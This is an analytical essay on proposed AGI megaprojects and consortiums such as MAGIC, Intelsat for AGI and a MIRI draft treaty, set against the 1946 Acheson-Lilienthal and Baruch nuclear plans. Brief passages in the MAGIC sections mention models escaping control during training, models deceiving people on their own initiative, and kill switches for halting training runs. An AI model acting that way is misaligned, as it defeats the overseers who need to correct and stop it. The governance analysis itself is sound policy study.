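# AGI megaprojects and consortiums: how proposals combine oversight with a monopoly on development

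## The proposals and the four functions they combine

An AGI megaproject is a proposed organisation, run by one or more governments, that would take over the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence from private companies. As of June 2025, Bostrom knew of no frontier AI effort controlled by a national government or an international organisation (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and a commission that advises the US Congress have proposed such efforts, usually naming them after older ventures, such as a Manhattan Project for AI, a CERN for AI or an Intelsat for AGI.

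Many of these plans would set up a laboratory to develop AGI. The organisation, or the treaty around it, would also stop everyone else from doing the same work, decide what the finished systems may do, and hold a claim on the profits. Proponents tend to defend all four functions together on safety grounds, but a safety argument may require only some of them, and they carry different risks.

### The basic vocabulary

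Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines it similarly, as human-level cognitive abilities, and keeps "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. Some proposals set the bar higher. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what Hatz calls superintelligence. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, requires an AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The definition can have legal force. Under Forethought's draft treaty, permanent arrangements must replace the treaty within five years of AGI's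 arrival, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, and a committee of experts would decide whether AGI had arrived if necessary.

Developers train these systems by having a computer process vast amounts of text or other data and gradually adjust the numbers inside a model to improve its answers. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Models trained with more FLOP have generally been more capable, so regulators can use the total to roughly estimate a model's capability before anyone has tested it.

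A compute threshold is a limit on the total computation used to train a model. A developer that wants to exceed it may have to report to a regulator or may be barred from training the model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one threshold of each kind and suggests 10²⁴ FLOP for the ban. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much. Compute is an attractive measure because chips are physical objects and cloud companies already track the size of training runs. But the threshold has to be reset repeatedly, because better algorithms let developers train stronger models under the same limit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years, partly because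 of cheaper chips and partly because of better algorithms.

Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model, however much the original training cost. This is why these proposals emphasize guarded buildings, background checks and computers with no internet connection.

### Four jobs

A town could have a single authority that writes the building code and inspects the buildings. The authority also puts up every building, since nobody else can get a permit. It occupies the buildings or chooses who does, and it collects the rent. A tenant who finds a crack in the wall has to complain to that same authority.

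The corresponding functions in AI are oversight, building, use and benefit-holding. Oversight means setting the rules for AI development, checking that developers keep them, and enforcing them. Building means training the most advanced systems. Use means deciding who may run a trained system and for what purposes, including military use and sale to the public. Benefit-holding means owning the profits, shares, patents and access rights that the systems yield, and deciding how to distribute them. Fusion means placing two or more of these functions in one body.

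Oversight and use are closely related. Oversight includes general rules, such as one against releasing any model that helps people make biological weapons, while use includes decisions about a particular model, such as whether to run it for a particular army or sell it to hospitals.

Building AGI jointly does not by itself create a development monopoly, in which only one body trains systems above a set level. Bostrom points out that Intelsat, one of the historical models, did not stop the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from setting up a rival, Intersputnik. A CERN for AGI would likewise leave companies and governments free to run their own projects unless a binding agreement stopped them, and he doubts that any version feasible now would be big enough to pull far ahead on resources alone. A legal monopoly therefore combines a moratorium on training above the set level with an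 exemption for one developer. States could adopt the moratorium without the exemption.

### The main proposals

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training AI systems above a set threshold and would share the benefits among themselves.

The national version is modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI lab employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project* (2024), that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would bring the leading labs into a merged effort under the national security state. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane option. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that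 Congress create a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

"CERN for AI" covers a family of ideas named after the particle physics laboratory that European states run together. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a well-funded institution where researchers with considerable autonomy build trustworthy AI. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke in July 2024 of pooling Europe's resources as CERN does, though The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024) described the details as scarce. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage concedes that his definition of a CERN for AI leaves open its goals, member countries, legal status and decision-making process.

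"Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026, is the newest of the four proposals. It proposes that a US-led group of democracies fund AGI, own it through shares, and hire one or more existing companies to build it. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global satellite communications network and paid its member states a return on their investment. Forethought published it as work in progress and does not expect to continue this line of research.

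The table shows where each plan puts the four functions. "Central body" means the consortium, project or laboratory itself.

| Proposal | Oversight | Building | Use | Benefit-holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Member states enforce the ban and check on one another; central body lowers the threshold as algorithms improve | Central body alone | Central body vets its research before release; member states might deploy later systems; military use not stated | Member states share equitably; owner of patents not stated |
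| The Project, from Situational Awareness | Government; checks on the project mostly left open | Companies and government together, perhaps as a joint venture | Government keeps military uses; companies get civilian uses later | Other countries get peaceful benefits in return for restraint; owner of the project's own profits not stated |
| Manhattan-type programme, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Not stated | Companies, with government contracts and money | Not stated | Not stated |
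| CERN for AI, several versions | Versions differ; rivals stay free unless a treaty binds them | Central body, with an exclusive right only in some versions | No common answer | No common answer; some versions share results openly |
| Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | Central body sets the threshold and approves or refuses large training runs elsewhere | Companies under contract; central body pays | Central body, by special majority | Central body owns the patents; investors and cooperating countries share the profits |

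Building is the only column in the table with an entry for every proposal, but the entries serve opposite aims. Hausenloy and colleagues want a single developer so that it can go slowly, and stop if it cannot show that its models are safe. The Commission wants a national programme in order to reach AGI first. Elsewhere in this debate, "racing" means cutting safety work or moving faster for fear that a rival will get there first, and it is treated as the problem. An argument for one of these projects is therefore not automatically an argument for the other, even though their organisational structures look similar.

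Under both MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, the organisation that is exempt from the compute threshold also helps set it for everyone else. Its involvement is reasonable, because the people training the largest models are well placed to know what a given amount of computation can produce. But a lower threshold also shuts out more competitors, so the organisation has a conflict of interest.

A proposal can assign the functions to different bodies. Under Forethought's proposal, contractors would develop AGI, while the project would keep the patents and decide on deployment. Bostrom would instead leave AGI to one or more companies with shareholders all over the world. He treats governance as having two halves, the ownership and control of those companies and the rules that governments impose on them.

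### How earlier surveys sorted the functions

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence", a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Scholars soon began comparing such proposals by function. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions in two groups. The research functions are conducting safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The rule-making functions are setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

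They then asked which functions served which of their four goals. For developing frontier AI internationally, their answer was "maybe" for spreading the technology, making its development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risk, but "no" for harmonising regulation. For setting safety standards, it was a firm "yes" for safe development and for harmonisation. They sketched four institutions and separated the one that sets standards from the one that develops or buys AI systems and gives countries access to them. The two could still link oversight to benefits without merging, for example by requiring a country to accept the regulator's rules before it got access to the other body's technology.

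In the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, coordination of policy, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. They noted that some joint research plans also include enforcement powers to exclude all other developers, which creates a monopoly. Their examples include MAGIC and Daniel Dewey's idea of a joint project with sole rights over hazardous AI, similar to the 1946 plans for atomic energy. Dewey himself thought his idea might be politically intractable. Maas and Villalobos also suggested four hybrid institutions worth studying, none of which combines the developer with the enforcer.

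Neither survey claims to be complete, so this gap is only weak evidence against such a combination, but it does mean that anyone who wants an overseer that also builds AI has to argue for the combination separately. Since then, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has predicted a patchwork of institutions covering several functions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), however, observed that proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. It suggested limiting the restrictions to the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research.

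### A test for each combination

Four questions help to separate the combinations that a safety argument needs from those that merely come with it:

1. Which danger does the fusion address?
2. What step does it perform in averting that danger?
3. Could a separate body perform that step?
4. What new danger does the fusion bring?

If the town's private builders had been racing one another and leaving the steel out of the walls, a building code and inspectors would address that danger directly. Merging the builders into one firm would also address it, by removing the rivals they feared, which inspectors cannot quite do. Whether the town needs the merger then depends on how much inspectors can see after the walls are plastered.

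Collecting the rent does not directly make any building stronger, but it could matter indirectly if the builders had agreed to merge only in return for a share of the income. Even then, a separate treasury could collect the rent and pay it out. Leaving it with the authority creates a new danger, because the authority would lose money whenever its own inspectors condemned a building.

The new danger with AI is often concentrated power, even if the systems work exactly as their makers intended. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Bostrom points out that AGI could open a path to coups by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. Aschenbrenner has the same fear about private companies, and thinks the head of a lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government without the help of the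 lab's staff, since AI would have replaced most of them by then.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the technology should be under the state's chain of command, where courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders can check its use. Bostrom is less sure that those checks would apply to a secret programme. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death.

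An international project changes who holds power but may not disperse it. Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Most of the gains in its own plan come from a monopoly on AGI development and limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The monopoly makes those limits harder to secure because it removes rival developers who might have acted as a check.

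## The 1946 argument that an overseer must also own and build

The oldest full argument for putting oversight and building in one body is the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which is about uranium. In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombings of Japan, the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold power. The consultants visited the bomb plants, argued for seven weeks, and wrote the report.

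In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant able to make bomb material, license and inspect most other nuclear work, and do its own research, including on explosives. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, and the plan grew out of their reasons for abandoning that approach.

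### Why inspectors were not enough

Nuclear programmes for electricity and for bombs share most of their steps. If nations promised not to make bombs but kept their own mines and reactors, inspectors would have to establish what the owner of each lawful plant was doing with its output. The consultants thought this hopeless, for human reasons even more than technical ones. By one estimate, a single uranium-separation plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as gauges, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Able people would not want to spend their careers auditing and looking for bad faith, and host countries would take every question as an accusation.

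Rivalry between nations made the problem worse. As long as nations could lawfully run dangerous plants, each would suspect its neighbours of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Adding inspectors would not remove that reason. The consultants unanimously concluded that a ban on atomic weapons that relied on inspection alone offered no prospect of security. They still considered inspection vital, and wanted to reduce the inspectors' job to one they could manage.

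### The red light

Barnard and colleagues proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only the Authority may mine uranium, nobody has to determine why others are mining it, because "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it" is illegal. They called an unauthorized mine a "red light". They also thought that the whole chain of work from mine to bomb was too large to hide, even if a nation could camouflage one part of it.

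If the Authority built the plants, it could also design them to be easy to check, whereas an outside inspector has to work with whatever the owner built. It could choose a method of separating uranium that was easier to control, or leave a deposit unmined because the output would be hard to audit.

The ban on everyone else provides the warning of a violation, and it would do so just as well if the Authority owned no mines. The consultants knew of a proposal to suppress the field and outlaw further work, but they rejected it. They did not believe anyone could enforce a ban on research, and they wanted the benefits, including electricity, radioactive tracers for research and perhaps treatments for cancer. Those benefits depended on dangerous plants, because the fuel for safe reactors had to come from unsafe ones. They estimated that each kilowatt from the safe kind would entail about one from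 the dangerous kind. So far, the case for exempting one builder from the ban rests on how much the world wants these benefits, and hardly at all on detecting violations.

### Why builders might make better overseers

The consultants argued that the Authority had to build in order to detect, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. In 1946 the separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required this. If someone found a compact method, an agency with only police duties might go on looking for giant buildings. The Authority therefore had to be at the front of the field, and they thought it could stay there only by doing the work itself.

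The consultants made a similar argument about staff. They thought a policing agency would attract the kind of man who had once joined a prohibition squad, while an agency that developed a new technology would attract people as the airlines had. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors mainly to give advice, and would learn more than a formal inspector could. This is plausible, but the consultants had no evidence for it beyond the comparison.

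An agency may have to do research to understand it, and may need interesting work to attract good people, but it could meet both needs without a monopoly, by running one laboratory among many. A monopoly's added benefit is that it removes lawful rivals, which reduces some of the fear that drives secret programmes.

### Where the line fell

The consultants proposed limiting the Authority's monopoly to dangerous activities. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could with small changes solve, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissionable material (the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion), and making that into a weapon. The monopoly would therefore cover uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. Others could use tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors under licence.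 Barnard and colleagues wrote that the Authority should have no monopoly beyond what security required, since too much centralisation might make "the price of security seem too high".

The plan's category of safe activities depended heavily on "denaturing", which meant mixing fissionable material with something that made it useless for bombs unless a nation went to great trouble to remove it. Doubts arose quickly, and less than two weeks after the plan's publication the State Department announced in a press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), that Manhattan Project scientists had met to consider how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing was not technically possible. Without it, the power reactors that the plan left to nations would have counted as dangerous, and the monopoly would have grown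 to include them.

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move in both directions as knowledge changed. They did not settle whether nations, a UN body or the Authority would move it. Much the same problem arises if an AI developer that is exempt from a compute threshold helps set it for everyone else.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also considered the risk that a government would seize the Authority's property. A UN guard could be little more than a token, so the report proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar facilities on theirs. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would review the Authority's work, roughly as congressional committees review a US agency. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might first have to persuade an international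 court. The plan combined oversight and development more thoroughly than any before it, but it still left some oversight to bodies outside the Authority.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full, keeps most of the consultants' reasoning. The Authority would do research so that it could recognise misuse, and any dangerous activity outside the Authority would be an "unambiguous danger signal".

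Baruch added penalties, which the treaty would fix in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, and Baruch wanted no veto to protect nations that broke this agreement. His reason was that a violator might build a bomb quickly. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

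The consultants' plan let the Authority own and build, but gave it no means of enforcement, which is one of the three parts of oversight. An Authority that owned every lawful mine could tell the world that somebody had opened an unlawful one, but could not close the mine. The consultants left that to nations, acting alone or together. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that critics including Acheson thought the fight over the veto was pointless for the same reason. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, and if they were unwilling to, abolishing the veto would not help.

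Baruch also loosened the ownership requirement. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and said that the form of control over uranium deposits should depend on local conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe read his plan as shifting mining and refining towards private industry, perhaps to protect American companies. Baruch could therefore give up part of the ownership that the consultants had thought essential, and still claim that the official plan provided the same danger signal.

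### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Nations would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States had the only bombs and would not give them up first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a uranium survey early on, while the United States kept making bombs until a later stage with no set date. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the survey could have shown American bombers where to strike.

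The Soviet Union also objected to international ownership itself. In the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko calls the Authority "a sort of international trust" that American financial and industrial monopolies would command. Ownership would let a hostile majority decide how much electricity a country gets, while inspection would only let it report on the country. The Soviet leadership was willing to discuss inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies in November 1946.

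The Soviet position may have been only for show. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given the bomb up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none to adopt its report, which included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Nothing came of the proposals because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

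### What came instead

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The world's stock of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Governments later gave some of the Authority's proposed work to separate organisations, but states with nuclear weapons kept them. CERN does open research and has no policing role. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects national programmes and promotes peaceful nuclear energy.

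The IAEA is close to the kind of inspectorate that the consultants had rejected. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the Security Council, but the agency itself cannot punish anyone. The paper also describes how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found violations.

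The consultants would have recognised this problem, but it is not clear that their plan would have avoided it. Under exclusive ownership, Iran's plants would have been illegal from the start of construction, whatever their purpose, but someone would still have had to find them. Exclusive ownership makes a discovered plant easier to interpret. It helps find plants only if the Authority's own surveys and contacts turn up more than an inspectorate would.

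The 1946 argument can't be checked, because no government ever handed over its mines. The plan's failure also doesn't prove much about monopolies. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, and the later founding of the IAEA gives that some support. But if Gromyko was right about Stalin, any plan that effectively denied him a bomb would have failed in 1946, including one with separate inspectors and no international builder. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, and they think the plan failed for several reasons, each perhaps enough on its own.

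The consultants' prediction about inspection is also hard to judge. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war even though nations kept their own programmes, but fear of retaliation could explain that just as well as inspection could, and the consultants had hoped for something better than either.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Whether the 1946 argument applies to AI depends on how similar AI is to nuclear technology, which people have argued over for years. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect than a reactor. Companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear work from early on. And AI has had no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger.

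Hatz defends the comparison anyway, arguing that it can be useful even if the likeness isn't close. Some works borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and one concludes from the Baruch Plan that a proposal will never look fair to rivals if it locks in one country's lead. Still others cite 1946 to show that serious officials once considered giving a monopoly away. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to reuse the 1946 reasoning, which only works if AI resembles uranium in the particular ways that reasoning depends on.

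Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear analogy is misdirecting AI policy but finds it helpful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. The heads of AI companies likewise decide alone whether to release models that could contribute to large-scale harm, although that harm would come later and through other people's misuse. The comparison is a reason against concentrating AGI development, because moving it from several companies into one project could leave the decision with a single person, unless the project's rules deliberately spread it among many.

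### Uranium and chips

The 1946 argument held that if only the overseer could mine uranium, any other mining would be a warning sign. This part of the argument applies least well to AI. Uranium had few commercial uses at the time, so a ban on private mining would have inconvenienced hardly anyone. Private use of AI chips cannot be banned in the same way, because businesses all over the world already depend on them.

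A compute threshold recovers some of the advantage. Any training run above it is illegal, so inspectors need not judge what the developer means to do with the model. They still have to find out what the chips in a lawful computing centre are calculating, which is close to the task that the consultants thought hopeless for reactors. An international authority could restore the full advantage by owning every large computing centre, so that anyone else who had one would be in violation. It would then be running much of the world's cloud industry, and the consultants' warning about the sacrifices security requires would apply.

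As with uranium, the ban makes unauthorised activity a warning sign, so an illegal training run would be at least as easy to recognise under a moratorium with no exempted developer as under a development monopoly.

Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that come from few places. Hatz describes a study by Sastry and colleagues that builds on this similarity but notes that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of a trained model's weights. Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful. He thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have already handled, if the checks focus on chips and governments develop the methods in time. An oversight body could do these checks without training any models.

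Barnard and colleagues wrote that their problem would be vastly harder if somebody learned to get atomic energy from clay or iron. AI is moving in that direction, because each time better algorithms force the compute threshold down, the monopoly has to cover more ordinary hardware.

The argument from knowledge holds up better. AI changes quickly, and people who have never worked on advanced models could easily miss a new and dangerous way of making them. But an overseer can hire people with that experience or do its own research on smaller systems. Many countries have already set up institutes to measure the risks of advanced AI, as Wasil and colleagues note, without first monopolizing its development. The 1946 reasoning is a much stronger case for giving an overseer its own laboratory than for giving it a monopoly on development.

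The consultants' protection against seizure works poorly for a trained AI model. Their plan spread reactors among nations, which created a balance because each country could seize only the reactors on its own soil. With a model, each additional site is another place where somebody could copy the whole thing. Keeping the model in one country avoids that, but it puts the host government in a position to seize everything, which the consultants wanted to prevent for any country.

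The planners of 1946 could also assume that uranium was fairly safe in the right hands. They worried about theft, diversion and seizure, but a guarded stockpile does not act on its own. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than accidents with bombs or power plants, because AI systems are complex and adaptive. If the AI system itself can be dangerous, the one lawful laboratory needs as much inspection as any unlawful one, and under the 1946 design many of its inspectors would be the people who built it.

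## The Multinational AGI Consortium: from a ban to a single laboratory

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the closest thing in AI policy to the Atomic Development Authority of 1946. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed it in October 2023, in a short paper that leaves aside whether governments would agree to it and what laws they would need. They present it as one possible way to stop unchecked AI development, and they want it to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

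The proposal uses two compute thresholds to establish MAGIC's exclusivity. A developer whose training run passed the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, would have to report to its national government and accept monitoring and regular audits. Hausenloy and colleagues give no figure for this threshold. Only MAGIC could train models above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

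Researchers in the laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger systems; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind. They also expect such designs to lose in open competition, because a system with internet access and more computing power is more useful and sells better. That is a good reason to want no competitors, but the ban would keep competitors below the limit even without MAGIC.

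Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons site, with "lifestyle monitoring" of staff and possible prison terms for anyone who leaked secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral country such as Singapore as the location. They are encouraged by the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose secret even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed bomb designs to Moscow during the war, so the project is a poor precedent for guarding a file that is easy to copy.

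MAGIC would be collective in that its members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems would come much later. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that openness conflicts with security, so they propose letting as many countries as possible join the ban but admitting only a small, vetted group to the research.

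### From late testing to a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues get from a worry about testing to a single laboratory in about one paragraph. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. AI systems can improve rapidly during training, so testing a finished model may come too late.
2. Overseers therefore have to watch the training itself and be able to abort it.
3. Watching training requires oversight that is constant and central.
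4. All advanced development therefore has to take place in one facility, with a ban on everyone else.

If a model can do harm before its developer releases it, for instance because someone steals it or it escapes control, overseers need to supervise its training instead of testing it late. But supervision only helps if the overseers know what to look for. Some capabilities of current models came to light only after millions of people had used them, as Hausenloy and colleagues note, so an overseer watching the training run would have missed them.

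If training is dangerous, it makes sense to monitor it constantly. Requiring a central body to do the monitoring needs a further premise, such as that governments would be lenient with their own companies or would distrust one another's reports. Both are plausible, especially between the United States and China. The paper argues for neither, and it leaves training runs between its two thresholds to national governments.

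The largest gap in the argument is the last step, from constant central oversight to a monopoly. A company can remain private while government inspectors watch it around the clock. Oversight requires a monopoly only if inspectors could not see enough inside someone else's laboratory, or could not stop a training run there in time. The consultants of 1946 believed this kind of claim about uranium, and it may be true of AI, but Hausenloy and colleagues offer no evidence for it. A monopoly might also be worth having because it would reduce racing, but that argument does not depend on when anyone tests the model.

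### Who enforces the ban

In the MAGIC paper, member states enforce the laboratory's monopoly. They would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above the limit, and check that other members did the same. Since cloud companies already track the size of training runs, Hausenloy and colleagues think members would need no new domestic monitoring at first. Later, members would keep a directory of AI chips and withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. At the time, the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train a leading model.

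MAGIC would do some oversight by lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, but it would have no inspectors and no authority over cloud companies. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that an auditor modelled on the IAEA could work alongside it. Their plan therefore separates most oversight from development, even though their argument for a monopoly is about oversight.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) gives the laboratory much more power. Miotti, a co-author of the MAGIC paper, wrote this companion piece for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. The paper makes MAGIC itself responsible for "preventing other actors from illegally developing advanced AI". MAGIC would set and update the threshold for the ban, certify the national regulators who supervise companies below it, and decide how much risk those regulators may accept. It would maintain a "kill switch", meaning the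 people, contacts and procedures for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. It would also be the only organisation training the most advanced models.

Miotti's own proposed first steps suggest that oversight can be separated from development, because none of them requires the overseers to train a model. Before MAGIC existed, one country would cap training runs, register the large ones, and pay a small team to watch for danger. In an emergency, the team would contact the developer or its cloud provider and order a halt. It would also hold drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

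The companion paper also sets a different standard for the laboratory than for companies. A company that wanted to train a fairly large model would have to convince an outside regulator that the risk was acceptably low. It might have to show that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that tricking it into misbehaving would cost more than $100,000. Miotti admits that experts don't yet know how to produce such evidence. MAGIC could go ahead once its own researchers and world leaders found the evidence compelling. World leaders are an outside check, but they would presumably get most of their technical advice from the people who wanted to build the system.

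Other plans by the same group put the ban first. Miotti also drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and would start with a moratorium. In 2024 Control AI, Miotti's organisation, published *A Narrow Path*. In its first phase, countries would immediately adopt laws and set up institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, along with a joint research project called GUARD. Humanity would turn to the science needed for transformative AI under human control only in the third phase. If the first phase can work as described, the ban could start without a central laboratory.

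The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would separate development from oversight. Only a joint international laboratory could build the riskiest AI that the rules still allowed, and a different agency would set the standards and monitor compliance.

### A ban with nobody exempted

The most detailed plan for a moratorium that exempts no developer is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They start from the view, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, even an international laboratory, builds superhuman AI with present methods. They reject all the existing proposals they list, including a joint global project,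 because nobody, not even a regulator, knows how to align such a system with human values.

The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure that the MAGIC paper suggested. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

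A developer planning a training run in the middle band would hand over its code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list, and the Technical Body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw something worrying. Any number of companies could operate under this constant, central oversight, which includes the power to stop training. The MAGIC paper had concluded that such oversight required a single facility. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant but does not run the plants.

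The comparison is limited because Scher and colleagues allow this arrangement only for models they expect to be harmless. They don't claim that inspectors could safely supervise a frontier training run. But they doubt whether anyone can make a frontier system safe, and that doubt applies at least as much to a laboratory that supervises itself as to one supervised by others.

To enforce the limits, governments would find all clusters of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and have them moved into declared facilities within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they were, and private owners could keep their chips. The size limit is based on how long a training run would take. One H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could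 therefore break the rules on approval fairly easily, but would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban applies.

Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also require slow cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would effectively prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors still could not tell what a facility was doing, it would have to switch its chips off. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues for focusing on computing power, because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have large amounts of it.

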